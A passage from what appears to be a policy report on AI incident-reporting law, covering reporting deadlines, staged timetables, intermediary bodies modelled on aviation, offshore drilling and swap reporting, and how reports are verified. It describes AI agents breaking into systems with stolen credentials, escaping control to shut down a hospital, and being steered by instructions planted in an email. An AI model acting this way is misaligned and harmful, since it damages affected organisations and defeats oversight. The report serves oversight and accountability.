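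The law must also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, but public accounts do not show whether Sam Altman knew of it when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, the clock might not have started by then. If the security team's knowledge were enough, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August, a seven-day deadline by 19 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, all before the meeting.

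Under the breach notification rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an American health privacy law, a hospital is considered to know of a breach once any member of its workforce or any agent acting for it knows, other than the person who committed the breach. An AI law could use the same standard and expressly name outside testing companies, because a contractor, like the laboratory that was testing Gemini, may see an incident first.

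An unread alert is harder to classify because no one knows what it contains. The law could treat the developer as knowing about an alert a few days after the software raises it. Staff would then have time to dismiss false alarms, but the developer could not delay a report indefinitely by leaving alerts unread.

### Incidents that nobody looked for

Even a deadline that runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred never starts if the developer does not look for incidents. A company that reviews its logs carefully will find more incidents, file more reports and attract more criticism than a rival that deletes its logs after a week. Lawmakers can address this by requiring developers to monitor for incidents, holding them to what they should have known, and setting a separate deadline for warning affected parties.

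According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, the Code of Practice already requires signatories to monitor outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other third parties clear ways to report incidents. This could help in a case like Hugging Face, where the affected company went public first. It would not have exposed the police tip, which left no public trace until Anthropic disclosed it.

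To find the tip earlier, somebody would have had to check what the model had sent. A law could give developers 14 days to screen every action an agent takes outside its test environment, such as a message, a form, a login or a payment. On the illustrative dates, Anthropic would have had to screen the tip by 29 July. The cost is uncertain. A developer may have billions of runs on record, but runs that never leave the test environment would not need this check, so the number to screen should be much smaller.

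Under HIPAA's "should have known" standard, a breach counts as discovered on the first day that a hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The standard suits a fast-changing technology because legislators don't have to specify the monitoring software. Its weakness is that a court judges diligence in hindsight, when the one relevant log entry among millions looks obvious.

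A fixed screening duty would make the standard more predictable. A developer that had screened its agents' outside actions on time could count its reporting deadline from when it found an incident. If it had not screened on time, the deadline would run from the date by which screening should have found the incident. If the developer had not screened, the 72-hour report on the police tip would have been due on 1 August.

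A developer that finds an old incident may learn that its report is already two months late and be tempted to keep quiet. The fine for lateness therefore has to be much smaller when the developer finds and reports the incident itself.

A deadline for warning affected parties mainly addresses delay after the first signs appear. The reporting clauses of SB 53 and the two House bills require reports to officials, but none sets a deadline for telling the organisation whose systems an agent entered. Under the GDPR, a company must notify the data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours, and must separately tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk.

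For AI incidents, the warning should come before the official report and require less evidence. A late warning leaves an intruder's route open, which is worse than having the recipient spend a few hours checking a mistaken one. A suspicion with a specific basis would be enough, such as a log entry of a connection to an outside server. The recipient's records may then help the developer determine sooner whether it has to report the incident.

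### A staged timetable

A single deadline forces a choice between a quick report and a complete one. Most of the newer instruments avoid this by dividing the report into stages. The proposed timetable below combines the 24-hour warning of NIS2, the 72-hour report of New York's law and the later updates of the Code of Practice. No AI law has adopted it as a whole.

| Stage | Deadline | What it must contain |
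|---|---|---|
| Warning to the affected party | 24 hours after a specific suspicion | The systems and times involved; addresses and accounts the agent used; whether the activity has stopped; a contact who answers day and night |
| Initial report | 72 hours after facts support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Dates of the event and of its discovery; how the developer found it; which model, and whether it was in testing, internal use or release; known effects; whom the developer has warned; what it has not yet checked |
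| First supplementary report | 15 days after the initial report | The sequence of events; data and credentials involved; results of a search for similar events in other runs; corrections |
| Further updates | Every four weeks, and within 72 hours of finding a serious error | New findings; progress on repairs; corrections |
| Closing report | 60 days after resolution, and at most six months after the initial report | Root cause; which safeguards failed or worked; changes made; other models with the same weakness; questions that remain open |

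The initial report should give both the date of the event and the date of its discovery, since the interval between them shows how well the developer monitors its models. The FRONTIER Act requires the date of the event but not the date of discovery. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act expressly requires only the second of these dates, although a description of the incident would often include the first.

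The six-month limit closes a gap in the Code of Practice. Under the Code, the final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, so a developer that keeps an investigation open can postpone its account of the cause. It must still file updates every four weeks, but these can contain little detail. A developer that has not found the cause after six months could say so and explain what it has ruled out.

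Extensions are less necessary when the first report is short. The GDPR allows a company to notify after 72 hours if it gives reasons for the delay, which is sensible for a form with many questions. The initial report above needs no extension, because "not yet checked" is an acceptable answer to most of its questions. An extension for the first supplementary report would be reasonable if, for example, the affected party had not yet shared its server logs.

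The main objection to quick reports is that they contain mistakes. Companies fear that an early error will look like a lie, and officials may act on it. Writing reports also takes staff away from containing the incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act therefore requires only what the developer knows at the time and directs the Commerce Department to accept incomplete first reports.

The Medicare case suggests that waiting doesn't reliably make reports accurate either. OpenAI notified Services Australia at least 29 days after its security team had recorded the access, and its email still didn't mention the credentials the model had retrieved. Under the staged timetable, the agency would have had a warning by 13 August, and officials would have had an initial report by 15 August, probably with credentials marked as not yet checked.

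False reassurance in an early report is much more harmful than a false alarm. A false alarm may lead the affected party to change its passwords unnecessarily, but false reassurance may lead it to stop looking while somebody still has access. The form should therefore make reassurance harder to give than a warning, by requiring a developer that reports "no evidence" of something to list the records it searched. The reader can then tell a thorough search from none at all.

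Accuracy matters most in the closing report, because engineers at other companies may change their safeguards based on the stated cause. Sixty days is a reasonable time to prepare the report, and nobody has to wait for it before fixing a security hole.

### One incident, several governments

Suppose a developer learns on the morning of 1 March 2027 that an agent it was using internally escaped its control, shut down a German hospital's computers and copied patient records. A patient died because of the shutdown. The developer operates the model partly in New York and has signed the Code of Practice.

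The developer must report to the EU AI Office by 3 March because the hospital is critical infrastructure. It must also report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If lives are still at risk, California's 24-hour notice is due on 2 March. Illinois also requires a report, but the length of its deadline is unconfirmed. The hospital has its own duties under NIS2 and the GDPR, and its first warning is due a day after it becomes aware of the incident.

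An American hospital would have 72 hours to report under CIRCIA once the rule takes effect. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists other US duties that can overlap with CIRCIA's, including defence contractors' duty to report to the Department of War within 72 hours and listed companies' duty to disclose to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days.

The developer would write at least four reports on the same facts while its staff were still containing the damage. The reports could contradict each other as the investigation progressed. The advantage of duplication is that an authority in one place may pursue an incident that another ignores. But each authority can accept a shared report and still decide for itself which incidents to pursue.

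CIRCIA contains a limited version of this idea. According to the National Law Review, a company can skip the report to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). How well it fits will not be clear until the government publishes the final rule.

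SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it intends to follow the designated standard, meeting that standard counts as complying with SB 53, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California.

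The designated standard must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. CIRCIA probably doesn't meet this requirement, because it is a general cybersecurity law. The FRONTIER Act probably would, since it defines incidents more broadly than California does and sets a shorter deadline. SB 53 allows the state to designate guidance, so the October guidance on control incidents could qualify, but California would have to decide whether a voluntary document sets an equivalent standard.

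As introduced, however, the FRONTIER Act would make any designation by California moot, because it would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting. States might argue that the word "new" spares the duties they already impose, but the sponsor's summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the clause is meant to displace.

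The July text would also open two gaps. First, the bill does not delay the ban on state duties but gives the Commerce Department 180 days to build the federal reporting channel, so developers might have no working duty to report to either level of government for up to six months. Second, the ban covers any event in training or testing that bears on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, while the federal duty covers only the bill's four categories of incident. States could not require reports of many near misses that federal law left out.

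Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal rule a minimum, so more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text has not appeared. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would displace only less stringent state laws. California's 15-day deadline would then presumably give way to one of 72 hours. New York's law is harder to classify because it has the same deadline as the July bill but a narrower definition of an incident. A state law with a 24-hour deadline and a narrow definition would be harder still, since it would be stricter on timing but weaker on which incidents it covers. Congress could avoid these disputes by directing courts to compare each part of the clock and the definition separately.

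A minimum standard would preserve state duties, and with them the problem of duplicate reports, unless Congress also created a single filing. The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of one, since state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. To replace separate filings, the law would need to go further:

- one form would cover everything that the participating authorities require, and the shortest applicable deadline would govern it;
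- the time of filing would count as the time of receipt for every authority, even if the receiving body forwarded the report late;
- each correction would go automatically to everyone who had received the original;
- each authority would keep its own power to ask questions and to enforce its own law.

Congress could impose this on federal agencies and allow states to accept it in place of their own forms, but it could not make the EU AI Office accept an American filing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several of the EU's own reporting duties and a longer GDPR deadline of 96 hours. Until the US and the EU agree on a common form, a developer could attach the same factual account to both filings and add only what each authority requires. In the hospital case, the developer would have to finish that account by 3 March, when the European report is due.

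## Who receives the report

When a developer reports directly to the authority that enforces the law, officials learn of the incident at once, but they can also use the report against the developer. California and the EU have chosen this arrangement, and both House bills would have developers report to the Department of Commerce. New York's RAISE Act set up an agency called DIGIT. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says DIGIT will both monitor incidents and enforce the law. An intermediary can separate these two jobs, but how far it does so depends on what it has to tell the authority.

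### Three routes

Under an intermediary-only route, the developer files with the intermediary, and the enforcing authority never sees the individual report. Under double filing, the developer sends the same report to both. Under escalation, the developer files with the intermediary, which must pass serious cases to the authority.

Suppose an agent, without instruction, uses a stolen password to read files at an accounting firm, and the developer reports this on a Thursday. With double filing, the authority knows on Thursday. With escalation, it also knows on Thursday if the intermediary's software forwards the report automatically, but not until Sunday if the intermediary takes its full 72 hours to decide whether the case is serious. With an intermediary-only route, the authority may learn about the case months later, from a summary that doesn't name the developer.

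The intermediary-only route should produce the most candid reports, because engineers can describe their mistakes without writing evidence for a prosecutor. Double filing loses most of this benefit because the company's lawyers will write both copies with the authority in mind. Under escalation, a developer can be frank about minor events but will be careful about serious ones, and it has a new reason to describe a serious event as minor.

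For enforcement, it is better if an authority receives the reports, because otherwise it can only punish what it discovers in other ways. Some evidence suggests that reporting to an enforcer also changes how companies behave. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study by Kesari (2023) of American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under these laws, possibly because companies took more care.

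In the same review of nine safety-critical industries, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims usually require opposite design choices. They suggest that a government wanting both may need more than one system.

An intermediary can pass reports on quickly. The US Coast Guard runs the National Response Center, a single contact point for reporting oil and chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. The center sends each report to the agency responsible. An AI intermediary could forward the developer's report in the German hospital example in the same way.

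### NASA and the pilots' reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. It soon decided that pilots would trust the programme more if somebody else received the reports, and gave the job to NASA, the space agency, which does aviation research but does not regulate airlines. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which works as follows:

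1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a voluntary report, with their name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts take out any report that concerns an accident or a crime. These go to the authorities with the reporter's identity still attached.
3. The analysts read the rest and may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA stamps the date on the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It removes names and other identifying details from the report.
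5. If the report describes a current danger, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Other reports go into a public database.

FAA regulations forbid the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. The agency also waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days of committing or discovering it. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved an accident, a crime or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. A pilot who qualifies keeps their licence and pays no fine, but the FAA may still investigate using its own evidence and record the violation.

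According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, ASRS had received over two million reports by 2023, or around 40,000 a year since 1975. Wei and Heim credit its success to this protection and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's model, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some of those later withdrew because they thought the scheme was ineffective. NASA's independence was not enough to make the scheme work. One difference is that a pilot can report to NASA without the airline's approval, whereas railway staff can do so only if their employer has joined the scheme. Legally requiring AI developers to report would solve this problem, since no company could decline to take part.

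Anonymity is harder to copy. Hundreds of thousands of people work in American aviation, so an unsigned report could have come from almost any of them, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If an intermediary published an unsigned account of agents that found a message board during a hacking test and attacked a website hosting AI models, everyone in the industry would know which developer it came from. ASRS also protects individuals who could lose their livelihood, while the duty to report AI incidents falls on companies. The aviation model would probably fit AI best as a way for engineers to report something their employer has not.

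### SafeOCS and the blowout preventers

SafeOCS is the closest precedent for mandatory reporting through an intermediary, because the law requires offshore drillers to report to it. In 2010, the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon rig, a stack of large valves designed to seal the well when oil or gas surges up it, failed to stop a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Afterward, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, wanted to know about smaller failures before they led to another disaster.

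SafeOCS began in August 2013 as a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses, according to SafeOCS's *Well Control Failure Reporting Guidance Document*. BSEE pays for it, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which is in a different government department, runs it. In 2016 BSEE made reporting blowout preventer failures compulsory, and the two bureaus agreed that the Bureau of Transportation Statistics would collect those reports too.

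An operator that finds a failure has 30 days to notify SafeOCS and the equipment's manufacturer. It then investigates the cause and sends in its analysis. The statisticians combine the reports, look for patterns and publish annual reports. They also publish online charts, which they update monthly, according to a SafeOCS presentation to the industry. A federal statute on statistical confidentiality, CIPSEA, protects the individual reports from freedom of information requests and from other government agencies, including BSEE, which is not one of the 14 agencies that can collect data under the statute's protection.

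In 2017, the first full year of compulsory reporting, operators reported 1,129 component failures, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. The reports came from 18 of the 25 active operators, which ran 45 of the 59 rigs. The totals don't show whether the other seven operators had no failures or didn't report them. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (2024) counted 994 failures for 2019, of which 84.7% were found during maintenance, inspection or testing and the rest while crews were working on wells. Most of the reports therefore described weaknesses caught in time, similar to the near misses an AI scheme would want reported.

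BSEE wrote reporting through a third party into its rules in 2019 and proposed to abolish it three years later. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2022) gives two reasons for the proposal. The bureau could not respond in time to certain failures if it learned of them only from an annual report. It also wanted to identify companies with more failures than average, because they might be maintaining their equipment badly.

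Seven trade associations objected in the American Petroleum Institute's *Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Revisions* (2022). They argued that confidentiality encouraged "full and frank" reporting, and that BSEE should ask the statisticians to send it data more often instead of abandoning the scheme. They added that BSEE already learned about failures from its inspectors, who visited each rig at least every 45 days, from the daily drilling reports its district offices saw, and from operators, who notified it whenever they pulled a blowout preventer up from the seabed.

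More frequent data would have addressed BSEE's first reason but not its second, because the bureau can't identify badly run companies from figures that leave out their names. The associations' arguments also conflict to some extent, because if BSEE already knew about most failures, confidentiality protected less than the associations claimed. It probably protected mainly the operator's analysis of the cause, which is more revealing than a line in a daily report.

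The final rule of August 2023 was a compromise. It kept SafeOCS but required operators to report to both BSEE and the designated third party from October 2023. The Department of the Interior's announcement, *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards*, quotes an official on having "appropriate visibility" over data on well integrity, which suggests that the deciding factor was BSEE's wish to see failures for itself.

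In February 2026 BSEE proposed to drop the second report and have operators file with the third party alone again. It said in the Federal Register (2026) that duplicate reports burden operators and that it would still have access to the results and trends. It didn't claim that operators had become less candid since 2023. The burden is small. BSEE estimated that the whole proposal, including changes unrelated to reporting, would save the industry $434,412 over ten years. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, the duty to notify both bodies was still in force in late August 2026.

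For some similar equipment, BSEE also has operators report only to an intermediary. Under eCFR's *What SPPE failure reporting procedures must I follow?*, an operator whose safety valve fails on a producing well notifies BSEE only if the bureau has not designated a third party. Comparing the two sets of reports before and after 2023 might show whether double filing makes operators less frank. That comparison would be the best available evidence for AI lawmakers, but BSEE's explanation for the 2026 proposal doesn't include it.

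The first Trump administration added the third party to the rules, the Biden administration added the direct report, and the second Trump administration wants to remove the direct report. BSEE can change the reporting route without Congress because its own regulations set it. If an AI law let a department choose the recipient, new administrations would probably make similar reversals.

### Swap data repositories

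Swap data repositories are private companies that receive reports the law requires, and the regulator can see everything they hold. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on, for example, an interest rate or the price of oil. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could not see who owed what to whom through swaps. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required firms to report every swap to a repository registered with a regulator, which for most swaps is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

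For a typical trade between a bank and a manufacturer, the steps are these:

1. The bank, as the dealer, sends the price and size to a repository as soon as technologically practicable. The full record is due by the end of the next business day. When neither party is a dealer, they have one more day.
2. The repository's software checks the record for missing or impossible entries. If it rejects the record, the bank has not met its duty and must send a corrected one.
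3. The repository publishes the price and size without naming the parties. For very large trades it waits, usually for at least 15 minutes, so that other traders can't exploit the news.
4. The CFTC, which can fine firms that report late, has direct electronic access to the full record.
5. The bank compares the repository's records of its open swaps with its own every 30 days, and has seven business days to correct any error it finds.

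The software checks can catch a malformed entry but not a plausible false one. Each of the two parties to a swap, though, has its own record of the terms. The nearest equivalent in AI is the affected party's server logs, and there is no second record of an event that never leaves the developer's computers.

In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, said that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" trades in the scheme's data. Those trades had cost JPMorgan more than $6 billion the year before. Firms and repositories had recorded the same kinds of information in different ways, so the CFTC struggled to combine it. Its standardised format took effect in December 2022, almost ten years after reporting started. If several AI intermediaries each designed their own form, they would probably create the same problem, with far fewer reports to learn from. The law should settle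 the form first, and there is little reason to have more than one recipient per country.

Competition between repositories can also discourage scrutiny. The reporting firm usually chooses the repository and pays its fees, so a repository that asks awkward questions can lose business. Dodd-Frank addresses this by regulating the repositories. Each must have a chief compliance officer, manage conflicts of interest, give every firm fair access and keep the data secure.

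### A route for each tier

SafeOCS protects frank accounts of minor failures but left its regulator without timely information, while the repositories give the regulator everything immediately but offer the reporter no protection. A law could use both approaches, with a different reporting route for each of the two tiers in the incident definition proposed earlier.

When a developer reports a first-tier event, such as a break-in by an AI agent or a theft of model weights, the intermediary would immediately forward a complete copy of the report to the enforcing authority. The law would specify which events belong in this tier, so the intermediary's staff could not choose to hold a report back. Developers should be only slightly less candid as a result, because they must report these events anyway and the affected party will often know about them.

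The intermediary would keep second-tier reports, the quarterly batches on attempts that the developer's own safeguards stopped. The authority would receive only totals and descriptions of common weaknesses. As in aviation, the protection would cover the report but not the underlying facts, so the authority could still demand the developer's logs if it learned about an event another way.

If the intermediary found a serious event in a protected batch, it would have to forward the report at once, and the developer would lose the protection for that report. This rule works only if the intermediary checks batches against the original logs, which neither NASA nor the swap repositories do.

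For serious incidents, the intermediary adds only modest benefits, because the authority gets every report anyway. Developers can file in one place for several governments, and the intermediary keeps a dated copy of each report, so an authority cannot quietly ignore it. A country with one competent authority would lose little by having developers report serious incidents to it directly and setting up an intermediary only for near misses, and it could start sooner.

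No law or bill described so far uses this combination. It is inferred from older industries, where the reports concern valves, aircraft and contracts. Experts understand these much better than they understand AI agents.

### The candidates

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommends reporting AI incidents to an independent external organisation, such as a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. The table compares six kinds of recipient.

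| Candidate | Who chooses and funds it | Could it pass on individual reports? | Role it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | Government | Not under the confidentiality law that protects SafeOCS | Near-miss batches |
| Research or testing agency | Government | Yes, if the law requires it | Technical analysis |
| Licensed verification organisation | The developer, from an approved list | Yes; the FRONTIER Act would require it for imminent catastrophic risks | A second source of reports |
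| Non-profit evaluator | Usually donors or clients, with access by agreement | Only what its agreements allow | Investigating for the intermediary |
| Industry body | Its member companies | Only what its members agree to | Voluntary sharing |
| New statutory body | Whatever the law provides | Yes | Main recipient |

A statistical agency would be the quickest option to set up for near-miss reports, since the staff, secure computers and confidentiality law already exist. Statisticians would need help understanding the reports, because an entry such as "agent obtained a token from a cached configuration file" means little to someone who has never worked with AI agents.

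Licensed verification organisations are private bodies that a government approves to assess developers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, probably about five companies, to hire one. The organisation would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar licensing system. An early version of the bill offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits.

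These organisations would know the developers' systems better than anyone else outside the companies. But a verification organisation that had approved a developer's safeguards would not welcome a report that they had failed, because the report would reflect badly on its own work and it could lose a client. Congress seems to expect problems of this kind, since the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether the verification industry remained independent. Regulators can have a similar conflict of interest. Wei and Heim note that an agency may avoid asking for incident reports if they might make it look bad.

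A non-profit evaluator has less to gain commercially, but it usually works with whatever access the developer grants. In the Hugging Face case, the period that METR and Redwood Research agreed to investigate left out OpenAI's first warning signs. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the large AI companies can limit what evaluation firms see or drop them. A statutory right of access would put an evaluator in a much stronger position, and an intermediary with that right could hire an evaluator for a difficult case.

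The Frontier Model Forum has the legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange between rivals, including safeguards for trade secrets and competition law. Its members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection or preparing for incidents. But the Forum defines incident reporting as notifying a government body, so it is not presenting itself as the recipient. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties, as it would if the Forum became the official recipient. Developers such as xAI, which is not a member, would also have to send their worst failures to a body that their competitors govern.

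A new statutory body is the best main recipient, because Congress could give it access to logs but no power to fine, and could write separate confidentiality rules for each tier. The main drawback is how long it would take to set up. An existing agency has already spent years writing CIRCIA's reporting rule, and a new body would also need premises, secure systems and specialists whom the developers are trying to hire. In the meantime, a named government office could take first-tier reports, and a statistical agency could start collecting near misses.

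### The pressure on the federal testing centre

In the United States, the obvious body to do the technical analysis would be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal centre that tests new AI models. It is part of the Department of Commerce and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, though nobody has shown that the White House has changed any. Others think that being closer to the president could bring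 the centre more attention and money.

The rest of the record is less disputed. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of starting. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

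None of this required anyone to break a rule or overrule a scientist. If an administration can replace the director, set the budget and decide what the centre publishes, the staff have good reason to anticipate what it wants. Public bodies can do this work, as NASA's half-century role in aviation reporting shows. But few presidents have had much reason to care about an individual pilot's report, whereas an AI incident can embarrass a company that the White House regards as vital to national security.

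The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. The Biden administration set it up under an executive order in 2022 to investigate major hacking incidents, and it had no power to compel evidence. It published a critical report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating the Chinese "Salt Typhoon" attacks on American telephone companies. The administration could not have abolished the board by memo if an Act of Congress had created it, though even then its survival would not have been guaranteed.

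### Founding terms

#### Legal mandate

The law that creates the intermediary should name it as the recipient, list the reports it must accept and give it the power to demand records. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does little of this for its reporting office. It would place the office under a new under secretary of commerce, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The text gives the office no money and no power to investigate incident reports.

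The mandate should also let people other than developers file reports. Matias and Zhang point out that when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it often can't see what the model does afterwards, so the businesses that use the model need to report too. Other sources can also add details about incidents that somebody has already reported. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports in the FAA's database of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, and added details to another 7%.

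#### Funding by levy

A levy is a charge that the law imposes on every company in an industry. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to supervise auditors, is funded by one. Listed companies and brokers must pay it, so the board does not depend on Congress for its annual budget.

If the intermediary needed $20 million a year, twice CAISSI's budget, and the five largest developers split the cost equally, each would pay $4 million. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.08% of revenue. The law should set the formula, charge smaller developers less, and require payment whether or not a company likes the intermediary's conclusions. It should not charge for each report, because that would penalize the companies that look hardest for incidents.

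#### Appointment and removal

The accounting board also shows the limits of a levy, which guaranteed its income but did not protect its leadership. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The commission removed the board's chair, William Duhnke, in 2021, and the next appointed chair, Erica Williams, left in 2025 at the request of the commission's new chair. Both departures followed a change of president.

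In the United States, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made it harder to protect federal officials from dismissal by ending removal protections for agency officials. A body that only receives, checks and publishes reports might have more freedom than one that can punish companies, but this is legally uncertain. Congress could reduce the risk by making the intermediary a non-profit corporation outside the executive branch and letting several institutions, such as state governments, engineering societies and the Government Accountability Office, appoint its board. Staggered six-year terms would stop one administration from replacing the whole board at once. The law could also require anyone who removes a member to publish the reasons within a week.

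#### Conflicts of interest

Board members and senior staff should not hold shares in AI developers or take money from them. A complete ban on hiring developers' former employees would be a mistake, because they are among the few people who can read an agent's logs and see what is missing. Barring them from their former employer's cases for two years would be more practical. An analyst negotiating for a job at a developer should also stop handling its reports.

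Conflicts of interest can also arise without payments. An evaluator that needs early access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest. A public register should therefore cover free computing time and privileged access as well as fees.

#### Data security

The intermediary would hold descriptions of weaknesses that several developers had not yet fixed, which would make it an attractive target for hostile governments and criminals. The simplest protection is for the intermediary to collect less information. It does not need model weights, and developers can usually explain which safeguard failed without including a working attack. The developer could keep the full logs, under a legal duty to preserve them, and let the intermediary's staff examine them on the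 developer's premises.

Staff also need a strong reason to keep the reports confidential. Under CIPSEA, anyone who knowingly discloses protected statistical data without permission faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. An AI law could apply the same penalties to leaks of second-tier reports. If hackers broke into the intermediary, it should have to tell every affected developer within 24 hours, so that each could work on fixing its weaknesses before someone exploited them.

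#### Duty to escalate

Automatic forwarding covers the first-tier events, but the intermediary will discover some dangers only by comparing reports, such as a flaw in testing software that several developers use. It should then be required to warn all users of the software within a day, without naming the developers that reported the flaw. NASA issues similar alerts for airports and aircraft.

The intermediary should also have to tell the enforcing authority when a developer ignores its questions or refuses to correct a report. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral period would be too long here. A developer may already have taken 72 hours to file, so the authority could hear about a continuing danger six days after the developer recognised it.

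#### Liability for its own failures

Developers would reasonably object to a scheme that punished them for the intermediary's mistakes. If a developer files on time and the intermediary forwards the report three days late, the developer has met its duty. The intermediary should be responsible for the delay, and for any harm to the affected party that a timely warning would have prevented.

Unlimited liability would make the intermediary too cautious. It might forward every minor report as urgent or refuse to publish anything a developer disputed, for fear of lawsuits. The law could protect judgements it makes in good faith and allow claims for missed deadlines, leaks and gross negligence. An outside auditor could send it test reports at night and on holidays and publish its response times. A test like that would have shown Services Australia that its security inbox went unread overnight.

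## How a report is checked

An incident report is a developer's account of its own failure, so verifying it means checking it against evidence that the developer did not select. The fullest public attempt so far, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, depended on OpenAI's consent throughout.

### From report to finding

In the earlier example, an agent used a stolen password to read files at an accounting firm. Suppose the developer reports that the agent opened 12 files and says it found no evidence that any were copied. The table shows the seven steps that report goes through.

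| Step | What the intermediary does | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Returns the form, because the developer has not listed the records it searched for signs of copying | The reporting duty itself |
| Evidence request | Asks for the agent's full record, and for every other run that contacted the firm | Consent, unless the law lets the intermediary demand records |
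| Comparison with logs | Finds 15 opened files in the firm's own server log | The firm's consent and access to the developer's records |
| Interviews | Asks the engineer who found the run when the first alert came | Consent, unless the law compels answers |
| Independent analysis | Repeats the task in a sealed environment to see whether the model steals passwords again | Access to the model, by consent or by law |
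| Finding on accuracy | Concludes that the developer missed three files and has not shown that the agent copied nothing | A right to issue the finding without the developer's approval |
| Follow-up | Tests three months later whether the promised safeguard works | A power to inspect, or an invitation |

The firm would probably share its log willingly, because it wants to know what the agent took. The developer has less reason to help. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the federal reporting office no power to investigate. The office could return an incomplete form, but it would need the developer's cooperation for the later steps.

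The evidence request should cover what the agent read as well as what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers planted instructions in an email that led Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to give away sensitive information without its user's knowledge. A log of only the agent's actions would show the leak but not the email that caused it.

The finding should mark each important statement separately as confirmed, contradicted or unresolved. For example, the statement about credentials in OpenAI's first email about the Medicare portal would be marked as contradicted, whether or not anyone had been careless. The enforcing authority should decide whether anyone is to blame.

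An intermediary could not take every report through all seven steps. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. The intermediary could fully investigate the most serious cases and a random selection of the rest, so developers could not predict which of their minor reports would be investigated.

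### The access that OpenAI gave

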